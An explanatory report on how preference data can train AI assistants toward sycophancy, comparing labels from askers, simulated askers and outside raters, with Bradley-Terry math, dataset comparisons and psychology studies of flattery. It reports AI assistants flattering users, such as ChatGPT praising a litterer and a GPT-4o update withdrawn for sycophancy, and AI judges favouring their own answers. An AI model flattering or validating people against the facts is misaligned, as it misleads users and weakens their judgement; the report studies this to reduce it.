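# Separating the person asking from the person rating in preference data

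## What preference data is and how it can reward agreement

Preference data is a record of judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. Companies use it to train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write more answers like the preferred ones and fewer like the rejected ones. If the people judging tend to favour answers that agree with whoever asked, the assistant can pick up the same tendency. Researchers call this habit of unwarranted agreement or flattery sycophancy. The judge may be the person who asked, a paid worker playing that person, or someone with no connection to the request.

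In one real request, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree branch after finding no bins in a public park. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the asker "commendable" for having looked for a bin (Fortune, 2026). Readers disagreed on the Reddit forum where people submit their own conduct for judgement. They reasoned that the city expects visitors to take their rubbish with them (WYSU, 2026).

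The same request and pair of answers can receive opposite labels, depending on who judges which answer is better. The person who left the rubbish has something to lose by picking the second. A hired worker who only imagines having left it has less to lose, though she may try to guess what such a person would like to hear. Somebody who walks in that park every morning will probably pick the second without much thought.

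It is harder to say how much people really split this way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 1,605 participants imagined being the poster in a dilemma where the forum had ruled against the poster, and another 800 talked to an AI model about a real conflict of their own. Both groups rated validating replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. This fits the park story, but the study didn't have an asker and an outsider rate the same pair of replies. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and the forum's readers had judged the poster's conduct, not the AI's replies.

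### From a pair of answers to a score

Preference data enters training fairly late. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. A model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text (pre-training), then to imitate curated example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then goes through the preference stage. Some developers add a further round on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

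Developers collect comparisons instead of more example answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of training. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a request, two answers and a label marking one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". "Chosen" only means better than the other answer, so both may be wrong. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers mostly discard that rating and keep only which answer was preferred. The label is then the same whether the rater leaned very slightly toward the flattering answer or was certain it was better.

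Developers then usually train a second model on the pairs, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. (Some methods skip this model and train the assistant on the pairs directly.) The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

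Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

The trouble is how much has to fit into that one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, together with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they happened to use. To see what agreement does in there, split the score in two. Let $q$ stand for how good an answer is on its merits, and $a$ for how agreeable it is to the asker, with 1 for the validating answer and 0 for the correcting one. Let $b$ be the extra weight a rater gives to agreeableness, over and above the merits. Then

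$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A-q_B)\,+\,b(a_A-a_B)]}}$$

In the park example, suppose the correcting answer is one point better on the merits (the numbers here are invented). A rater with $b = 0$ prefers it 73% of the time. If the person who left the rubbish has $b = 1.5$, the validating answer has a net lead of $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, and that person prefers it 62% of the time. For an outsider with a mild preference for kindness, say $b = 0.4$, the net lead is $-0.6$, so the outsider prefers the validating answer 35% of the time.

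In 1,000 labels from askers like this one, the validating answer wins about 622 to 378. A reward model that fits those labels will score it higher than the correcting answer by $\ln(622/378)$, or about 0.5. A model that fits the outsiders' labels will score the correcting answer higher by 0.6, even though both answers are word for word the same as before. The asker-trained scores don't show that the validating answer was a point worse on the merits, or that it leads only because askers gave it 1.5 points for telling them they had done nothing wrong.

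When both answers validate the asker, or both correct them, $a_A - a_B$ is zero and $b$ drops out of the formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same point more generally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they argue that only mixed pairs, with one answer agreeing and one correcting, can shift the reward of agreement relative to correction. They also point out that this kind of bias favors whatever the asker thinks, not a particular side of a debate. A dataset in which half the askers blame the park and half blame the litterer looks balanced, but it can still teach a reward model to favor agreement.

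OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the assistant is then trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the reward favours agreement, the update pushes the assistant toward agreement, and stronger optimisation can push it further.

Public reward models do favor agreement on a minority of requests. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. That is a large share for questions with a known right answer, though the corrections scored higher on most of them.

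In practice, $b$ is probably not constant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an assistant, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. On one published test, the version instructed to be objective agreed with users' stated views 55% of the time, the version with no special instructions 72%, and the most sycophantic version 90%. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version with no special instructions. With about fifty people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small bonus for flattery. Still, the pattern looks more like a penalty for disagreeing than a reward that keeps growing with agreement.

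It is also unclear how much of a finished assistant's sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each step of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the study did not directly test a product that learns from millions of users' votes. Still, the result means that much of the sycophancy may remain even with cleaner preference labels.

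### Three kinds of label

A *first-party label* is a judgement by the asker on an answer to their own real request. Chat products collect these labels through thumbs-up buttons and by asking users to choose between two answers to a question they just typed. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so it is not a preference pair, but developers can still train on it. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified a shift with several causes.

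Votes on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, also come from the person asking. Visitors type a request, read answers from two models and vote for one. But a visitor who types a riddle to trick the models has much less at stake in the answer than someone asking about their marriage, and their votes are recorded the same way.

A *simulated first-party label* comes from a hired worker who writes a request, or imagines having written it, and then rates the answers. Much early training data was of this kind, with a contractor chatting with the model and choosing between two replies at each turn. A *third-party label* comes from someone who did not write the request and has no stake in the answer, such as a contractor who receives a stranger's request and two replies, or a doctor who reviews medical answers.

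So "contractor ratings" could mean either of the last two. To tell which, an auditor needs to know who wrote the request and whether the rater was instructed to judge as that person or as herself.

### When agreement is right

*Validation bias* is the tendency of labels to favour the answer that agrees with or praises the asker when the case calls for correction. For example, someone planning a café writes that selling 200 coffees a day at $4 each will make a profit of $800 a day, forgetting the cost of beans, milk and rent. A rater who prefers "Great plan, you've clearly done your homework" to an answer that points out the missing costs is showing validation bias. If the same person adds that she would rather close on Sundays to be with her children, an answer should agree and help her plan a six-day week, because that decision is hers. This is *warranted agreement*, which applies when the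 asker's claim is sound or the matter is theirs to decide.

A model may agree with a user because the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 6. A model that answers 6 genuinely agrees, while one that answers 5 disagrees and is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) call strongly challenging a valid claim "inappropriate pushback" and distinguish it from inappropriate agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) counts only praise that exceeds what the work deserves, so somebody has to judge what it deserves. Two educators who did this agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers' own labels at 0.45 on average. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

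Auditors who count every agreeable winning answer as a fault, without checking whether the asker was right, will misjudge the raters in a direction that is hard to predict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was, then computed how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In crowdworker comparisons from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, this margin was +10.6 points overall, +14.5 where the asker had made a valid factual claim, and only +3.4 where the asker had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. An auditor who read the overall figure as flattery would largely be blaming raters for recognising correct statements. In Chatbot Arena votes, the overall margin was lower, at +8.6, but an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss the margin of +23.4 on invalid moral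 and interpersonal claims.

The café and park numbers show why the averages mislead. If a rater has the same $b = 1.5$ but the asker is right, so that the agreeing answer is also one point better on the merits, that answer wins 92% of the time instead of the 73% it would win without the bias. The majority label is correct either way, whereas the bias flips labels in cases where the asker is wrong. An auditor can learn about $b$ from cases where the asker is right only if they know what the margin would have been without the bias.

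Comparing askers with outsiders is difficult when outsiders also supply the standard. Cheng and colleagues used the forum's verdict to decide whether it was wrong to leave rubbish on a branch. Labels from similar outsiders will tend to look unbiased against that standard, almost by construction. Factual errors make a cleaner test, because a wrong sum is wrong whoever looks at it, but they leave out the personal advice where flattery may do most harm.

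### Moving the judgement away from the asker

Does having someone other than the asker judge the answers reduce validation bias, and what are the drawbacks? Lambert lists the first part as an open question in data collection, asking whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers, and credits the inspiration to the AI researcher John Schulman. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separating the two roles would give less sycophantic reward models and assistants, but they did not test this.

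On their reasoning, $b$ has two parts. The first is self-agreement, the tendency of people with a mistaken belief to prefer answers that agree with it. Since people usually believe what they write in their prompts, this should bias labels most when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers. Using a separate rater removes this bias unless the mistake is a common one that she also believes. The second part is a preference for answers that feel supportive or save the asker's face. Separation does little about this, because a rater can have that preference on a stranger's behalf without sharing the stranger's belief. The gain from separation therefore depends on which part is larger, and the conjecture relies on the first being larger.

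Separating the asker from the rater is difficult partly for logistical reasons. A conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, with each new message responding to the last answer, and Lambert considers such data impractical to collect if the person writing the messages cannot also rate the answers. The outside rater also lacks some of the asker's knowledge. She can spot the missing rent in the café plan more easily than its author can, but she cannot know how much the Sundays matter. If she marks down the answer that goes along with them, she adds a new error to the data while trying to remove an old one.

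## Choosing who gives the label

A company that collects preference labels has to decide what it wants to learn from them before it can decide whom to ask. Suppose the person who left the rubbish votes for the validating one of the two park answers. That vote is accurate if the company wants to know which answer people in the litterer's position would rather read, but mistaken if it wants to know which answer is right about litter.

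### Three jobs a label can do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play for a company. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference data.) Under *extension*, raters stand in for the company's designers, who have no time to judge every pair. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Under *evidence*, the designers use raters' judgements to learn either a fact (whether a dose of medicine is correct) or what a community thinks (whether people would find a joke offensive). Under *authority*, raters' decisions bind the company because of who the raters are, much as a jury's verdict does, even if the designers disagree. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, but argues that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative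 sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound.

Each job calls for different raters and checks. For extension, a company should hire raters who tend to agree with its designers, ask them a question such as "Which best fits company policy?", and compare their answers with "gold" labels that the designers wrote. Disagreement among these raters is mostly noise, so a majority vote is enough. For evidence about facts, the company should hire people who know the subject and ask them what they know. Agreement among them is a good sign because they are all trying to get the same facts right, and a majority vote is defensible here too.

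Condorcet's jury theorem supports using a majority of raters. If each rater is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. But if raters share a bias that makes each of them wrong more often than not, adding more of them makes the label more consistent and more often wrong. In the invented park numbers, an outsider preferred the correcting answer 65% of the time, and a majority of three outsiders would prefer it 72% of the time. Someone with the asker's bias preferred it 38% of the time, and a majority of three such raters would prefer it 32% of the time.

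Evidence about a community's views requires either a representative sample or raters who are good at judging what others think. There is no reason to expect these raters to agree. If 70% find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive, the result is that split, which a majority label would discard. If raters instead have the authority to decide how the assistant behaves, they also need to be a representative sample, and they need to be asked about the decision itself, such as whether the assistant should be able to give this answer at all. The company then cannot drop raters for disagreeing with its staff or with each other. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule is the usual starting point.

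Coyne does not separate raters who asked the question from raters who didn't, but it is fairly easy to work out which raters suit each case. Third-party labels suit extension, because a company can train contractors to apply its policy but can't realistically train its customers. They also suit evidence about facts, ideally with raters who know the subject, since people often ask because they don't know the answer. Users' own votes are direct evidence of what users like, whereas a simulated first-party label is someone else's guess at those votes. Authority over public questions, such as whether an assistant should take a stance on a disputed election, belongs to a representative panel.

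The woman planning the café has a more ordinary authority over her Sundays, because it is her life. That authority does not extend to other people's cafés, but a reward model trained on her vote will apply what it learned to those too.

### Splitting one judgement into several

Coyne mainly advises breaking the overall judgement into parts, each with its own raters and rules. For the café plan, someone who has kept accounts could check for the missing rent, the owner could judge whether the answer respected her Sundays, and contractors could judge the tone against company policy. He cites one study in which labels for separate aspects outperformed overall ones. Some developers had already tried simpler splits.

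*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected separate helpfulness and safety labels for the assistant it released that year. Hired annotators compared answers under a different set of guidelines for each, and Meta trained a reward model on each set of labels. On new helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model did so 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The two sets of labels therefore carried different information, though the difference was small on safety. Meta did not include a single model trained on an equal mix of both sets in this comparison, and it measured how well each model predicted the annotators' choices, which may have been wrong.

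For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of conversations. In one, workers sought help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply, so that they could go on tricking it. The researchers came to believe that these opposite directions made it difficult to combine the two sets to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters mostly pick the better reply in both cases.

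Neither company had agreement with the asker rated separately from other qualities. An answer that praises the café plan but leaves out the rent would go to the helpfulness raters, who have to weigh its warmth against its error in a single choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, came closer. Its raters scored correctness apart from overall helpfulness and could tick a box for answers that "should have addressed a false premise, mistake, or ambiguity in the prompt". An auditor could learn a lot from that box. But the preference label was still one overall comparison, so a rater could tick the box for a flattering answer and still prefer it.

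With splitting, somebody also has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne accepts this, but replies that any single score already contains an unstated weighting. He leaves open whether sycophancy comes partly from giving raters the wrong job. The park example suggests it could, if a company collects evidence of what askers like and then treats it as evidence of which answer is right.

### Who asked and who rated in published datasets

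OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly on requests from its customers and labels from its contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Customers wrote 26,584 (80%) of the 33,207 requests used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the user meant and to skip requests that were too unclear.

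For training, the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation OpenAI reversed that order, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on a standard that gave more weight to pleasing the user than the one OpenAI used to judge the result. In borderline cases during the evaluation, raters had to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves, so they partly took the asker's point of view. Coyne classes the project as extension, because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them.

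Anthropic released its helpful and harmless data as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves, then picked one of two replies at each turn. Anthropic told them to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful and honest attempt to "help me". Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the workers as rating *as if* they had written the requests, but by Bai and colleagues' own account, the workers did write them. However, they wrote them for pay, and a worker who makes up a question about introducing a new dog to the family cat doesn't need the answer. The labels also came from a small group, with roughly 20 workers supplying about 80% of the data at an early stage.

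Llama 2's annotators likewise wrote a request and then chose between two answers, and Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process, but annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, so some requests had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top.

The volunteers behind *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) rated replies more as outsiders. Under their guidelines, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, research claims, and avoid judging a reply by their own beliefs. Chatbot Arena's visitors rated replies to their own requests, so they didn't have to imagine being the asker. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries, who chose among four answers at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of that dataset describes the raters but not the people who wrote the requests.

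Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets separate the person asking from the person rating most clearly. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues took requests from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and had 17 other models write new answers. In longer conversations, they also replaced the chatbot's earlier turns. The original askers never saw the new answers. More than 6,400 hired annotators from 77 countries and regions rated them, with three to five people on each pair of answers. Nvidia required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. HelpSteer2-Preference, its smaller predecessor, used the same number of raters per pair but had no code or multilingual requests.

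The table compares these arrangements. Its last column classifies each dataset by this report's three kinds of label, though some datasets fit them only roughly.

| Dataset | Who wrote the request | Who rated the answers | What raters had to do | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly customers, some contractors | Contractors | Infer what the user meant | Mostly third-party |
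| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Judge whether the reply would "help me" | Simulated first-party |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers | Check facts and set personal beliefs aside | Mostly third-party |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Hired annotators | The same annotators | Apply Meta's helpfulness or safety criteria | Simulated first-party |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Probably hired annotators, as for Llama 2 | Hired annotators | Choose an answer and sometimes improve it | Probably simulated first-party |
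| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | Vote for the answer they prefer | First-party |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Chatbot users | Three to five hired annotators per pair | Compare answers to a stranger's request | Third-party |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Chatbot users | Three to five hired annotators per pair, with specialists for some subjects | Compare answers to a stranger's request and check facts | Third-party |
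| Community Alignment (2026) | Unclear | Annotators in five countries | Choose among four answers | Unclear |

Only Chatbot Arena clearly has first-party labels, and none of these datasets was built around people rating advice on something that mattered to them. HelpSteer3's third-party annotators had instructions to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset gives a reward model almost no direct training in correcting someone who is about to put their savings into one stock.

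### Labels written by AI

Most of these datasets predate 2025. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers have since given AI models a growing share of the rating. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the company writes principles and a model judges answers against them. Coyne sees two of the jobs he distinguishes mixed here. The principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model's reading of a word like "harmful" is a kind of evidence, drawn from the human writing it learned from.

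An AI judge still needs instructions about whose perspective to take. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a judging prompt very close to Anthropic's old instructions to crowdworkers, except that the judge must consider whether a reply would "help the user" instead of "help me". That change turns a simulated first-party label into a third-party one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI judges worked from nearly the same guideline as the project's human annotators, with up to eight labelled examples attached. If those examples favour agreement, that bias could spread to a very large number of AI labels.

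AI judges resemble some human outsiders. For *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students independently labelled answers to 300 requests. The students agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and AI judges agreed with them about as often or more, up to 90%. An AI judge therefore looks like a fair substitute for a fourth student on that task. The study did not involve the people who would have asked such questions, so it doesn't show whether the judge would pick the answers they wanted. The AI judges also agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which may partly reflect shared habits.

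A judge with no stake in the answer can still be biased. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which wrote the labels for two widely used datasets in 2023, is known to favor its own answers. In a small training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge told to value qualities such as supportiveness can also push a model toward unwarranted agreement.

Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He also says that much of the human effort now goes into writing requests and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

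### What developers disclose

Anyone auditing a current assistant will struggle to fill in its row of the table. Chalkidis searched the public documents behind six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to August 2025, for answers to ten questions, including how each developer hired and prepared its raters and where the requests came from. Most of the answers came from three early papers, on InstructGPT, HH-RLHF and Llama 2. For GPT-4 and later models, he found nothing further from OpenAI about who its raters were.

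The later documents Chalkidis quotes give little detail about raters. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention data work platforms whose workers select preferred outputs, among other tasks. Meta's document for Llama 4 mentions human data from vendors combined with synthetic data. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, he found no information on how the companies chose their raters. OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, but he found no account of who judged which answers were sycophantic. Of the six model families, only Claude had published preference data, the HH-RLHF dataset from 2022.

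Even good documentation is easy to misread when it does not distinguish the person asking from the person rating. Chalkidis counts about 41,000 InstructGPT requests from customers and wonders how OpenAI collected comparisons from people it had not trained. But the figures in Ouyang and colleagues only show who wrote each request, and contractors ranked the answers. An auditor who made the same mistake would classify most of the dataset as first-party (rated by the person who asked) when it is third-party.

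According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human ones he lists. Nvidia published HelpSteer3's labels and full guidelines, which is more than most developers do. But Wang and colleagues trained their best reward models from a Llama 3.3 model, and Meta has not published the preference data behind the Llama series. If one of these reward models favoured agreement, a researcher would have trouble telling whether the tendency came from Nvidia's raters or Meta's.

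This lack of disclosure matters most for first-party labels, where the person who asked also rates the answer. OpenAI did not describe how it had used thumbs-up data in a GPT-4o update until after it had withdrawn the update. Lambert notes that some developers train on users' choices between two answers, while others only use them to compare models. Users have no easy way to know how their choices will be used.

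### The case for askers and the case for outsiders

The person who wrote a request knows what she needed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who only reads the request may misjudge what she intended. Their contractors marked about 8% of the requests used for the reward model as ambiguous, but they could only mark ambiguity they noticed. For example, "make this email shorter" looks clear to a contractor who doesn't know that the email is to the writer's landlord and has to keep the paragraph about the broken boiler. The writer would notice immediately if an answer dropped that paragraph.

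The person asking is also the right one to judge some parts of an answer. If she wants a blunt or five-line answer, an outsider who prefers a gentle or thorough one isn't correcting a mistake. This argument is strong for tone, length and personal plans, but much weaker for whether the café will make money.

An outsider has no stake in being right about the café, and a company can train and check her more easily. It can give her pairs with known answers, or give the same pair to five people and compare their answers. Bai and colleagues found these checks hard to apply to workers who wrote their own conversations, because every conversation was different. They tried having workers review each other's choices, but agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Writers who took up difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. When the two disagree,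 the writer may be biased or the reviewer may be missing something, and the score is the same in both cases.

Checks on outside raters can remove good ratings. HelpSteer3's raters reached a kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated that figure after keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. This is sensible if the rater who disagreed was careless, but if four raters liked a warm answer and the fifth noticed that it had left out the rent, the filter removes the fifth rating.

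The choice of rater therefore depends a good deal on the request, and many requests, including the café plan, need ratings from both the asker and an outsider. A single preference label cannot show that the asker was right about one part and the outsider about the other.

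## When askers rate the answers to their own questions

When the person who left the rubbish compares the two park answers, they are reading judgments of their own conduct, while an outsider is reading judgments of a stranger's. Psychologists studied this difference using human flatterers long before chatbots existed, and their results give some reason to expect askers to rate agreeable answers higher than outsiders do.

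### Why flattery works on the person it is about

Most people think fairly well of themselves, so a compliment tends to match what they already believe, and they have little reason to question the motive behind it. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, write that flattery also succeeds because compliments are pleasant, raise self-esteem and leave people feeling that they owe something in return. An observer gets none of this and is freer to wonder what the flatterer wants. According to Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, a 2002 paper by the psychologist Roos Vonk showed that observers question a flatterer's sincerity and rate the flatterer less favourably than the target does.

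People can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received praise from faces on a screen. They rated the flattering face as more flattering than the others, yet they felt happier with it than with a control face and liked it more. They liked sincere praise even more, but this preference was weaker among participants who generally sought praise more. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises older experiments in which people also liked a computer more after it had flattered them, although in one of these only experienced computer users did.

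In thirteen studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that observers who saw a leader grant a favour to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They also thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. An asker who votes for a flattering answer is in a similar position to that leader, and an outsider might well think the asker had fallen for it. But that opinion of the asker doesn't show which answer the outsider would have picked. The observers' suspicion also depended on the flatterer having something to gain, such as a promotion, and a rater may not suspect a chatbot of wanting anything.

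In two small experiments on political speeches, observers were not put off by flattery. Cavazza and Guidetti first had 63 Italian students read a speech by a candidate for student representative. Those who read praise for their own department rated him 5.31 out of 7 on average, those who read praise for another department 4.98, and those who read no praise 4.61. Only the difference between 5.31 and 4.61 was statistically significant. In the second experiment, 134 students read a speech by a politician to either students or farmers. Praise raised his rating by 0.25 points when he was speaking to students and by 0.32 when he was speaking to farmers, and the students were no more suspicious of his motives with one audience than with the other. Cavazza and Guidetti think observers took the compliment as a sign that he was kind. This is weak evidence against the idea that outsiders reliably see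 through flattery, because the effect was only just significant and the speeches were fictitious.

Observers can also err in the other direction. Chan and Sengupta (2013), in *Observing flattery*, found that people who watch someone else receive a compliment compare themselves with that person and feel a flash of envy. The envy produced a negative gut reaction even when the compliment seemed sincere and the observers thought well of it on reflection. In the earlier formula, an outsider's $b$ (the extra weight she gives to agreeableness) could then be negative. If the café plan were excellent, she might mark down an answer for saying so.

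### Ratings of validating and critical replies

In the flattery experiments, people mostly gave their opinion of the flatterer, but their opinion of the answer matters more for preference data. Cheng and colleagues measured opinions of the answer in three experiments, two with imagined conflicts and one with real ones.

For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues chose four forum posts in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They used GPT-4o's reply to each post as the validating version, then had the model rewrite it in the same style as a critical reply, using a human reader's argument. In one experiment (804 people), they also varied whether the wording was warm or machine-like. In the other (801 people), they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Each participant read one reply, wrote a message to the other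 person in the conflict, and then gave ratings from the poster's point of view.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a past conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after validation than after criticism, in points on scales that went up to 7.

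| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, wording varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
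| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, the replies changed people's view of the conflict more than their rating of the reply. Validation raised their sense of being in the right by 62%, 43% and 25%. In the messages they wrote, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after validation. This is a particular problem with first-party labels, because an answer may already have changed the asker's mind about the question by the time they rate it. Someone who now believes the park was to blame will sincerely rate the answer that blamed the park as good.

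Warm phrasing had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or on how right they felt. This suggests that participants were responding to the verdict, so making the correcting answer friendlier would probably not close much of the gap. People who thought a human wrote the reply rated it 0.64 points higher than people who thought an AI wrote it. But validation affected both groups' sense of being in the right to a similar extent, so distrusting AI does not protect a rater from that effect.

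Participants also could not easily tell the validating AI from the critical one. They described both as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Asking raters whether an answer was objective would therefore be unlikely to expose the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often read "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. The gap of 0.46 to 0.90 points in quality ratings could therefore reflect higher ratings for validation, lower ratings for criticism, or both.

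### Imagined conflicts and real ones

Every difference in the table is smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that real askers are less biased than people playing the part. If real askers were less biased, that would count against the idea that a personal stake is the problem.

People who imagined being the poster read a single finished reply, while people with a conflict of their own talked for eight rounds and could argue back. They had also lived through the conflict, so their views of it were probably harder to change in either direction. They were a more selected group too, because the researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who didn't remember a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples. The difference in quality ratings may also be partly chance, because the 95% confidence interval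 for real conflicts (0.27 to 0.66) overlaps with both intervals for imagined ones (0.30 to 0.97 and 0.56 to 1.25).

A bigger problem is that nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. In the imagined ones, forum readers had blamed the poster, which gave some basis for calling the validating reply a mistake. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to condemn whatever the participant had done. Suppose a woman left a cousin off the guest list for a party because he had started a fight at the last one. If the model calls this morally unacceptable, she has good reason to give it a low rating. Some of the 0.46-point gap therefore probably comes from cases where the validating model was right to agree with the participant, and the data can't show how much.

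Both groups also rated from the asker's side, so comparing them doesn't show how outsiders would rate. A much more informative study would have three people rate each pair of replies to a real conflict: the person in the conflict, a worker imagining being that person, and someone with no part in it. With independent judgements of who was in the wrong, a researcher could compare $b$ directly across the three kinds of rater.

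### Votes on people's own conversations

Developers usually collect choices between two answers, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask for these. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), members of the public in the UK and US talked to two unnamed AI models about whatever mattered to them, then said which was better overall. By June 2026 the project had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models. These are first-party labels, but the raters had signed up for a study and may have cared less about the answers than someone who turns to a chatbot for help with a problem.

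Prolific had a language model score each conversation for how well the AI achieved the user's goal, how long the conversation was, and how much the AI flattered the user. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Raters also slightly preferred the shorter answer.

This ratio is less reassuring about flattery than it looks. Prolific reports that surface qualities decided between 6.6% and 9% of contests, depending on the period. If wins on substance were about two and a half times as common, together they made up less than a third of the votes. In the rest, the better answer might also have been the more flattering one, or the two answers might have been about equally good. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of flattery.

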